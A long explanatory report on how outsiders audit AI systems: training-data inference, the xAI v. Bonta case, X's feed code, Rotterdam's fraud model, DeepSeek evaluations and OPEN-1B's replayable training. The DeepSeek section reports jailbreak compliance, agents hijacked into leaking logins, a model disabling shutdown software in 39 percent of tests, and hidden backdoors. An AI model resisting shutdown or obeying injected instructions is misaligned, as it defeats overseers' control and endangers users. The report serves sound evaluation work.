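Since companies rarely grant access to their data, researchers have tried to work backwards from the finished model. One method, membership inference, uses the model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular item was in the training data. Training tends to make a model better at predicting what it has seen. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, a tester with access to the model's probabilities can calculate its average prediction error, or loss:

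L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The tester compares this with the loss on similar texts that the model cannot have seen, such as ones written after its training ended. An unusually low loss suggests that *x* was in the training data.

A normal loss is weak evidence of whether the drawing was in the training data. The drawing would be one of more than a billion images, and might have changed the weights only slightly. If OpenAI trained Astra once with the drawing and once without it, the two models could behave so similarly that no practical test would show which one had learned from it.

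Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Let *π* be the probability, before the test, that the developer used the item. Let *t* be the share of used items that the test detects, and *f* the share of unused items that it wrongly flags. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the developer used the item is

π(1 − t) / [π(1 − t) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose *π* is 50 percent, *t* is 10 percent and *f* is 1 percent. A positive result raises the probability to 91 percent, but a negative one lowers it only to 48 percent. A negative result would be conclusive only if the test never missed an item (*t* = 100 percent). A tester would struggle to establish that for a particular drawing without training some models with the drawing and others without it.

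Extraction is a more direct method, in which the tester tries to make the model reproduce an item. A long, exact copy is strong evidence that the model was trained on the item, but not proof, because the model may have learned the passage from a quotation or a repost, or assembled it from fragments. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the item was absent. Shen and colleagues note that even determined attempts cannot extract every item in a training set, and a developer may also block outputs that copy known works. The illustrator could not try to extract the drawing itself from Astra, because OpenAI describes Astra as a model that outputs text. An image generator could produce a similar picture, but the similarity might come from an imitator's work.

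People can make detection easier by planting a distinctive marker, such as a random string that appears nowhere else, in their work before anyone collects it. If a model completed the string, that would be hard to explain unless it had trained on the work. Shen and colleagues suggest further research on such markers and on cryptographic methods that could let developers prove things about their data. Markers can't help with a drawing that has been online without one since 2015, and a model that doesn't reproduce a marker may still have learned from the page.

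These methods can therefore sometimes show that a developer used data it denied using, but they cannot confirm a true denial, even if the developer lets people test its model freely.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI wants to avoid even the general summary that California requires. It sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late December 2025, three days before the duty took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public. Forcing it to reveal them would, it says, take its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. It added on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

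xAI also argues that the law is too vague, and that it violates the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak about how it builds Grok. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. California replies that the summary gives customers facts about a product. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes Bonta's description of this as "classic commercial speech", which states can regulate more freely. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that such laws deserve a relaxed standard of review because they help people make informed decisions, and that this one does not appear to burden xAI unduly.

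On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought it probably regulated commercial speech, so California would have to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. In the extracts that The Volokh Conspiracy published, he wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. Someone might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. He also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage, because the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a list of topics.

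The trade-secret claim failed because xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their statements without apparent difficulty. If California accepts those statements as adequate, xAI will struggle to show that it must reveal anything valuable. LawAI, a legal research institute, also notes that general information is harder to claim as a trade secret than a specific recipe. In xAI's favour, the law covers models released before its enactment, when the company might reasonably have expected to keep its data secret.

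California also faces a trade-off, because a vaguer summary threatens trade secrets less but gives consumers less information. A doctor could not learn from OpenAI's statement whether its models had been trained on medical journals. Bernal wrote that the litigation might show that high-level summaries have "limited utility" for important decisions, and that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on its speech claim. A summary detailed enough to be clearly useful would strengthen California's reply to that claim but also make the trade-secret claim more plausible.

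The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins. In the meantime, Bernal has paused the rest of the case, and xAI still has to comply with the law.

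Even if the law survives, California may find it hard to enforce. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty, so enforcement will probably rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law. Shen and colleagues put the maximum penalty under that law at $2,500 per violation. The state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is much harder than showing that they lost it because a company used their work. After Anthropic's copyright settlement, a company may well decide that a vague summary is a smaller financial risk than a detailed one.

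### Contents without reasons

The proposals so far would all give outsiders more information about what is in the data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that this information would still not make companies accountable, because knowing what a dataset contains does not explain why a company included it. Orr gives the example of web crawlers. Nobody outside the large laboratories knows how their crawlers find pages or decide which to collect first, and research on crawlers shows that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. A speaker of a smaller language might accept that a company has little text in that language, but object if a crawling rule had skipped most of the text available.

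Orr also argues that documentation tends to make dataset building look tidier than it was. People improvise a series of decisions and then describe an orderly process, so readers cannot see where the company might have chosen differently. The European Commission's template does little to prevent this. It includes a question about the purpose of a crawler, but a company can answer, as OpenAI did, that the content may help make its models more useful and safe.

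The illustrator needs reasons less, at least at first, because whether OpenAI used the drawing is a factual question whose answer could be grounds for a lawsuit. Reasons matter more to people who want to change how a company selects its data, but reasons are harder to verify than a dataset's contents. A searchable dataset would let an outsider measure how much Polish text it contains. An outsider who wanted to know why it didn't contain more would need the crawler's code, internal messages or testimony from the people who made the decision, because a company can easily write a respectable explanation afterwards.

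## Source code: X's recommendation algorithm and Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score

AI companies keep their crawlers' code private, but outsiders have read the source code of two other consequential systems. The social network X publishes code for its feed. Rotterdam gave journalists the code of a model that scored welfare recipients' risk of fraud, and the journalists also obtained the trained model and its training data. They could measure how much being a woman or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score. Readers of X's code found many mechanisms but could seldom tell how strongly any of them affected a feed.

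In ordinary software, programmers write the rules themselves, so a reader who finds a tax rate in the code knows what the program will charge. In machine learning, the code specifies which inputs to use, what kind of model to build, and how to adjust the weights until the predictions fit the training data. The weights hold what the model learned. If the hypothetical loan company ran the same training code on the records of two banks, it would get two models, and one might give applicants lower scores for career breaks while the other ignored them. A reader of the code could see that both models receive the applicant's work history, but couldn't tell which one penalises a gap in it.

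### What X released

Twitter, now X, published part of the code behind its For You feed on 31 March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that any interested person would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the system first gathered roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed. A trained model then predicted how likely the user was to like each post, reply to it and so on, and the system combined the predictions into a score:

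score = Σ mᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of an action and mᵢ is a multiplier for how much that action counts. X also calls the multipliers "weights", but it sets them itself as configuration values. Filters remove unsuitable posts, and the system mixes the rest with advertisements.

X has since published several more versions.

| Release | Main additions | What outsiders still lacked |
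|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the feed's code, and a file of multipliers | Trained ranking model, data, many settings, much of the safety code |
| September 2025 | Code that uses labels from X's language model, Grok | Trained models, Grok's instructions, live settings |
| January 2026 | A rewritten system with a Grok-based ranking model | Trained model, multipliers |
| May 2026 | A small trained model and code to run it | Full-size model, multipliers |
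| August 2026 | Multipliers, filters and more of the ranking system | Independent confirmation that X runs this code |

PPC Land (2026) reported that Musk promised in January 2026 to release "all code" that determines which posts and advertisements X recommends, and to do so again every four weeks. But the rewritten code contains fewer rules for readers to find. In its description of the system, X (2026) says that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and now relies mainly on the Grok-based model. A researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a political slant into the code, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. This is plausible, but readers cannot confirm or refute it from the code. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win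 for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers did not find the release useful for understanding how X works.

With the May update, outsiders could for the first time run a ranking model without training their own. X describes this model as "mini", with two layers, so its predictions may differ from those of the model behind real feeds. The August release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger and included the multipliers, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, told TechCrunch that people could run systems such as the ranker outside the company.

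### What readers found

The 2023 code revealed things that Twitter had not advertised. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) reports that Twitter collected statistics on Musk's experience of the site and fed them to the system it used to test new features. Twitter kept similar figures for lists of prominent Republicans and Democrats. It soon deleted this code from the public version. Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for people who followed them and by two for people who did not.

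An accompanying file gave the multipliers. A reply counted as much as 27 likes, and a reply that the post's author engaged with counted as much as 150. A hypothetical example shows how much the multipliers can affect ranking. Suppose post A has a 20 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply, while post B has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 1.5 percent chance of a reply. With the 2023 multipliers of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, post B scores higher, 0.2275 to 0.1675. The multipliers published in August 2026 lowered the reply multiplier to 5.0. If a like still counts 0.5, post A now scores higher, 0.125 to 0.100.

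Readers could not have done this calculation from the September 2025 release. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found 30 multipliers in the released code, all with a default of 0.0. With those values, the formula would give every post a score of zero, so X must have kept the real ones elsewhere.

Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, made the most systematic attempt to read the code. It ran to about 615,000 lines, so they started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help follow references and checked every claim about the code themselves. For each component, they recorded how much an outsider could inspect:

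- both the rule and its values, as with a filter that drops every post older than 48 hours
- the rule without its live values, as with the 30 multipliers
- only a request to another system, as with the ranking model and Grok's labels
- only a name, as with a table of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into people's feeds

The code could not be traced further at 13 points, where running it depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. Most of the important decisions were made in those unreleased parts. For example, the code can remove posts that Grok labels as spam, but it does not show how a post gets the label or how often Grok is wrong. X may also not use some of the published values. If it has kept the defaults, the score of a reply from someone the viewer does not follow is multiplied by 0.75 twice, which leaves 56 percent of it.

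By 2025, the explicit multipliers of two and four that boosted paying users had been removed or were in code that no longer ran. This change does not show that X had stopped favouring its subscribers, because the ranking model still received each author's verification status and could have learned to raise or lower scores based on it. Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring matched posts that differ only in this status, but an auditor would need the model to do this.

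A mechanism that appears in the code may not affect the feed. The 2025 release still contained old components that the new feed never used, and these referred to 36 settings that X had removed. Bekavac and Mayer write that they would have reported false findings if they had not checked which code the feed could reach. In 2023, some less careful readers claimed that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine, but Messing found that the code belonged to Spaces, an audio product. Others mistook search-result settings for the feed's multipliers.

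Grok can also label a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this, which is useful evidence, but only about the published part of the system. The code can also count how many posts of each leaning a user sees, but outsiders cannot learn whether X has switched this on or what it does with the counts.

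### What needed the live platform

Reading the code could not establish which posts reached more people. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) notes that outsiders could not replicate the main ranking model from the 2023 release. The study instead used the number of times Twitter had shown posts to people during two weeks of January 2023, and found that the algorithm amplified content from low-credibility sources. No other platform then provided such counts through its API.

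Bekavac and Mayer cite two more outside studies of the live feed. In one, researchers set up artificial accounts around the 2024 US presidential election and found that new users' default feeds leaned right. The other was a randomised experiment, which found that ranking by predicted engagement amplified emotional posts hostile to people outside the author's group.

Such tests can establish that a feed has a tendency, but they can't easily show why. A rightward lean could come from the choice of candidate posts, the ranking model, the multipliers or the boost for subscribers. The code shows where each of these could act, so the code and the tests are most useful together. Twitter made it harder to combine them by restricting researchers' access to its data just as it released the code. Messing put the new price of access at $500,000 a year, and Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo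 Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, name restricted data as one reason outsiders could make little use of the code. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to some non-public data, and Bekavac and Mayer offer their 13 gaps as a list of what to request.

### Is it the code X runs?

No outsider has shown that X's published code is the code that runs the live feed. Messing saw nothing to suggest that the 2023 files were fake, but genuine files can be incomplete or out of date. Musk said in March 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the original public repository received two substantive updates in the next two and a half years.

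People can now run a version of the ranker, so a user could compare its ordering of posts with a real feed. A close match would be some evidence that X uses similar code, but a mismatch would prove little, because X has data that the user lacks, tests different settings on different groups of people, and may have changed the model since.

Someone would need to inspect X's servers to settle the matter. In July 2026, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised to open the whole codebase after a security review and invite third parties to check that the running system matched it. Hutchinson's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) notes that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. The account of the August release that Slashdot quotes mentions no such inspection. It does describe a new page where frequent posters can download a file of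 any labels that X has applied to their account or posts. The file could help someone who suspects that X has hidden their posts, but they would have to take it on trust.

### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting company Accenture built the first version. During an investigation, officials could request bank statements or visit the recipient's home and count toothbrushes, and the recipient could lose their benefits over a small error.

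Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries for the code, trained model and training data of systems like this one. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code.

At first, Rotterdam disclosed only the training code, a list of the model's variables and their importance, evaluations of its performance and a handbook for data scientists. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* calls what the journalists could do without the training data a "partial audit", covering data quality, reliability, transparency and accuracy. The list showed that age was by far the most important variable but, like the bar chart that Xuan and colleagues tested, it did not show the direction of any effect. Nobody could have calculated from these documents whether the model gave a higher risk score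 to a 25-year-old or a 60-year-old, or whether a woman would have scored lower as a man.

The city released the model file only after months of negotiation and the prospect of a court case. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The file that displayed the charts also contained the underlying records of 12,707 people, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam said that "this should not have happened" and later asked the journalists to delete the data. They decided that the public interest justified keeping the records until they had published. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) observes that most municipalities are less forthcoming. The fullest audit in this field therefore depended partly on an accidental disclosure that other outsiders can't count on.

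### One change at a time

The model took in 315 variables about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' opinions. It consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine tests, such as whether the person was female, and the results determined a number. The model combined the 500 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and treated the top 10 percent as high risk.

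Lighthouse Reports tested the effect of a person's sex by making two copies of the training records. It set everyone in the first copy to male and everyone in the second to female, left everything else unchanged, and ran both copies through the model. This is the same method as the paired test of the loan system, but it uses thousands of real records instead of invented applications.

By definition, 10 percent of the original records lay above the high-risk line. In the all-male copy the share was about 9.0 percent, and in the all-female copy about 11.3 percent, or roughly 1,140 and 1,440 of the 12,707 people. The same people were about 1.25 times as likely to be flagged when recorded as women. Since nothing else in the records had changed, the model itself must have caused the difference.

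A simple comparison of the real men and women would have understated the penalty for women. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but the gap grew to almost 0.02 when the journalists changed only sex, because other characteristics had partly hidden the penalty. For parents the opposite happened. Lighthouse Reports found them over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but giving everyone one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the over-representation came from things that tend to go with parenthood, such as a past relationship.

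The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished WIRED article, starts with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and makes several changes in turn. A higher rank means higher risk, and people ranked above 27,000 could face an investigation.

| Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16,815 |
| Made female | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Given two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
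| Made single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Given trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

After three changes this person is still just below the cutoff, and adding money trouble puts her above it. The figures for each step would differ if the changes were made in another order, because each answer in a decision tree determines the next question. The ranks are estimates, because the journalists did not have the scores of all 30,000 recipients and simulated them from the average and spread that the city provided.

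### Accuracy, disparities and the city's reply

Language mattered more than sex. When Lighthouse Reports changed everyone's data to show poor Dutch, people were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as when it changed the data to show strong Dutch. The model did not receive anyone's ethnicity, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. People were more than five times as likely to be flagged when their data described a migrant mother as when it described a single Dutch man.

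The model was also not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it 50 percent better than random selection. Random checks found a rule breach in about 21 percent of cases, so the model's choices might have found one in about 32 percent. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original proposal for model cards, looked at another measure of the model's performance and called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh given the 50 percent improvement, but the breaches included honest mistakes on forms, so even a correct prediction did not mean that someone had cheated.

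Only 52 of the 12,707 records in the training data were for people under 27, when there should have been about 880. The model nevertheless treated youth as the strongest sign of risk. Neither the code nor the model file could have shown how few young people were in the data.

Lighthouse Reports could not establish whether the model made more errors about women than about men, because the city withheld information on which people in the records had broken the rules. If women broke them more often, some of the difference in scores could reflect behaviour, though it could also reflect whom the city had investigated in the past. The records were also unrepresentative, since about half of the people in them had broken a rule. Changing one detail in a record sometimes produced an unlikely person, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The journalists repeated their tests on artificial records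 and got mostly similar results.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It agreed that the Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, but pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly. It had stopped using the model in 2021, after a critical outside review. That year, city councillor Richard Moti had insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output". The code included a script for testing whether the model flagged some groups too often, which might have reassured a reader. The city told the journalists that it had never run that script, although it had run similar tests.

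The journalists relied on the city's word that the file was the model it had used in 2020 and 2021. Rotterdam's word is easier to believe than X's word about its feed, because Rotterdam was confirming evidence against itself. The journalists' result applies only to that version, since the city retrained the model every year. Rotterdam declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

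### What else an auditor needs

An audit of AI models for electricity grids helps separate faults in code from faults in weights. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Jagadeesan Nair, 2026) examines models that predict how much power each generator should supply. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair rewrote the description of a grid in 13 ways that left the physical grid unchanged, for example by listing its connection points in a different order. A sound model should give the same answer each time, but all 17 model configurations failed at least six of the 13 checks.

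Two of the configurations were released models with trained weights. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair compared each with copies that had random weights. On their overall measure, the trained and random versions passed and failed the same checks, so training had neither caused nor fixed the failures. In one of the models, GridSFM-Open, they traced the inconsistencies they investigated to a programming error and three unstable choices in preprocessing, the steps that turn raw records into inputs. Someone with only the code could have found faults like these. But the size of the inconsistencies depended on the weights, and they were usually larger in the trained models, so the code alone would not show how wrong the predictions could be.

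Weights without preprocessing can mislead an auditor just as badly. To run the loan model as the bank does, a tester would need the trained weights, the preprocessing steps, the constants used to rescale each number and the order of the inputs. A tester who swapped age and number of children would get a score for a two-year-old with 35 children, possibly with no error message.

Rotterdam's code was valuable for this reason even after the journalists had the model file. They used the code and data to find more than 130 rules linking one variable to another, such as that a parent must have at least one child. These rules helped them avoid scoring many combinations of traits that no real person could have. The data also showed that the model never received the text of caseworkers' comments. Preprocessing turned any comment into a 1 and a blank into a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect.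 Half of the people in the data had a 0 for native language, and when the journalists asked, the city did not know what that value meant. People with that value were over-represented in the high-risk group.

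## Open weights and a replayable training run: DeepSeek and OPEN-1B

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, posts the weights of its large language models online for anyone to download, whereas Lighthouse Reports had to negotiate for months to get one model file from Rotterdam. These "open-weight" releases are almost the reverse of X's early releases, which contained code but no trained model. Outsiders can test what DeepSeek's models do without asking the company, but the releases don't include the training data.

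In September 2026, researchers at the company Gensyn released a small language model called OPEN-1B, together with its data, its code and a way to repeat any step of its training exactly. Outsiders can therefore check how training produced the model's weights, which they cannot do for any DeepSeek model.

### Testing without permission

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

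The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and the differences in security were larger. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. CAISI also tested agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

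CAISI needed the weights to find the source of these narratives, because a slanted answer in DeepSeek's app could come from the model or from a filter the company runs around it. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developer's API, so the slant appears to be in the model.

CAISI has an interest in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the findings as evidence that "American AI dominates". According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the findings could also help members of Congress who want to ban DeepSeek from government devices. *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Hartford, who makes "uncensored" models, calls the evaluation a political hit piece. It objects that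 nobody can repeat tests on private benchmarks and that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama. It also accuses CAISI of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and a downloaded copy, which does not.

The complaint about private benchmarks is fair, but the one about open models is only partly fair, because CAISI included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Hartford invites doubters to run the weights at home and watch their network traffic, which is a good test of whether a downloaded model secretly sends data. The test is less reassuring for agents, which may have tools for using the internet. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent users' login details to attackers.

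Open weights make this dispute much easier to settle than most. The files for R1-0528 don't change, so a sceptic can try jailbreaks on the exact version CAISI tested, even years later.

### Repeating a developer's test

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, by running the weights on rented cloud hardware with the settings that DeepSeek recommends (CAISI, 2026). It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This check guarded against the kind of set-up error that could have misled the auditors of Rotterdam's model.

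Overall, however, V4 Pro did better on DeepSeek's tests than on CAISI's. By DeepSeek's figures, it was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind the leading US models, roughly level with GPT-5. The table gives some of the scores.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
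| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | CAISI's selection from a university platform | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

To estimate the gap, CAISI combined the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks into one measure by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumed that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

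p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. On the published scale, each 200 points of ability triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

V4 Pro trailed the US models most on the hacking tasks and on the two benchmarks that CAISI kept or obtained privately. This may be because DeepSeek's training data contained some of the public questions. It may also be because the private tests measure abilities that V4 Pro lacks, while the mathematics tests are now too easy to separate the best models. The scores fit both explanations. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad, but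 outsiders still can't repeat the tests that contribute most to the eight-month gap. If the questions were published, outsiders could repeat the tests, but developers could also train on the questions.

Having several independent testers helps with this problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested V4 Pro's hacking abilities, and planned to test another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on the same basis once its weights were public.

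Testers can also work without the weights. In October 2026 the Chinese safety group Fangcun ran 34 evaluations on a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, using only the public API. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), when the model was warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown, that fell to 2 percent. Fangcun had no funding or special access from DeepSeek, so its test was as independent as CAISI's, but it had less control over what it was testing. The tests ran from 4 to 25 October, although DeepSeek released this version on 17 October. Fangcun may have tested older models for comparison before then, but an API user relies on the company to say which version is answering.

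Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it might behave differently in normal use. Researchers with a model's weights can look for signs of this recognition in its computations. They can record the numbers that each layer passes to the next, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. They can also calculate the exact probability that the model gives to any passage, which the membership tests described earlier require.

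Users can also change the weights, for instance by training away a model's refusals, as makers of uncensored models do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese open-weight model, cautions that safeguards may not hold when users host the model themselves. Outsiders therefore learn little about a modified copy by testing the original files.

### What the weights cannot settle

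Recreating DeepSeek's models from scratch would require the training data, although Hartford writes that DeepSeek published enough for anyone to do it. DeepSeek has described how it acquired data for V3, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* finds that the description does not distinguish between what the company crawled and what it took from existing datasets, for example with e-books. Testing the model could not prove that a particular novel was absent from the training data, just as it could not for the illustrator's drawing.

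Claims about how a model was trained are just as hard to check. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. DeepSeek has said that some web pages in its data contain many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of V3's initial training. A DeepSeek model that sometimes sounds like ChatGPT could have learned this from ordinary web pages or from answers the company collected on purpose, and its weights would look much the same in both cases. Internal records or testimony could show which happened.

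An outsider also can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Hartford is right that CAISI's report contains no evidence of one in DeepSeek's models. But an ordinary benchmark is very unlikely to include the trigger, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. The House committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

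### Replaying a training step

An outsider with the full training data and code could look for a backdoor's source and check whether the developer had secretly added anything. Several developers publish both, including the Swiss team behind Apertus, which wrote the highest-scoring EU training summary. But someone who repeats the training exactly as published still gets slightly different weights, because computers round the result of almost every calculation.

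A machine that keeps only three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition. It would calculate 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. AI chips split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in different orders, so the same training run produces different weights on different chips. Repeating a run therefore can't expose a dishonest developer, who can blame any small mismatch on rounding.

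*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gensyn removed these differences. Its software library, RepOps, does every sum in a fixed order and makes all supported chips round the same way. Where chips handle very small numbers differently, the library follows the least capable chip. It also calculates each random number directly from a starting value (the seed) and the number's position in the sequence. The order of the training data depends only on the seed and the list of files, so it stays the same however many machines take part.

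The team trained OPEN-1B on 48 Nvidia H100 chips, eight in each of six machines. It released the weights, the training code, a dataset of about 450 billion tokens from four public collections, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every 100 steps. It also published a hash, a short fingerprint like the one in the loan example, for each of the 80,957 training steps. Each hash covers the step's data, the weights, the optimizer's records (the running averages that guide each update) and the gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions.

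To replay a typical step on one computer, an auditor's program does the following:

1. It loads the weights and optimizer records from just before the step. If the step falls between two checkpoints, the program would have to start at the earlier one and replay the steps in between.
2. It uses the seed to work out which 1,152 passages, each 4,096 tokens long, the model saw in that step.
3. It takes the place of each of the 48 chips in turn and calculates the gradients from that chip's 24 passages.
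4. It adds up the results in the same order as the original machines did, first within each machine and then across the six.
5. It updates the weights, calculates the hash of the result and compares it with the published hash.

If even one bit of the result differs, the hashes will not match. The auditor can use a consumer Nvidia card, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and should get the same result on each.

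Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so the final state depends on every earlier step. Someone who repeated the whole month of training would have to end with the same final hash. Donaghy and colleagues write that this hash "definitively proves" that they trained the model as declared, but it proves this only once people have replayed the steps. Until then, a matching hash on a downloaded copy shows only that the user has the right file.

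### Sharing the work and paying for it

Few outsiders could replay the whole run alone. Gensyn's software processed 42,100 tokens a second on one machine with eight H100s. At the same speed per GPU, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay all 400 billion tokens of training, and a laptop would take far longer.

Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to certify different steps until they have covered the whole run. Random checks would quickly expose widespread cheating. If 1 percent of the steps were false, 300 random replays would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, by the same arithmetic as in the paired test of the loan system. If only one step were false, the same 300 replays would have less than a 0.4 percent chance of finding it. Auditors would have to check about 76,900 different steps to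 raise that chance to 95 percent.

Checking every training step matters because an attacker can add a backdoor with only a few pieces of data, as Donaghy and colleagues note. They do not report how many steps outsiders have checked so far. Each auditor also has to trust the others, since someone could certify a step without replaying it. But a false certificate is easy to expose, because anyone can replay the same step.

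Another weakness is that the auditors use Gensyn's own library, RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues provide but describe as proprietary. An error or hidden instruction in the library that affected the original training would affect the replay in the same way, and the hashes would still match. A second team that wrote its own version of the library from a public specification could provide a much stronger check.

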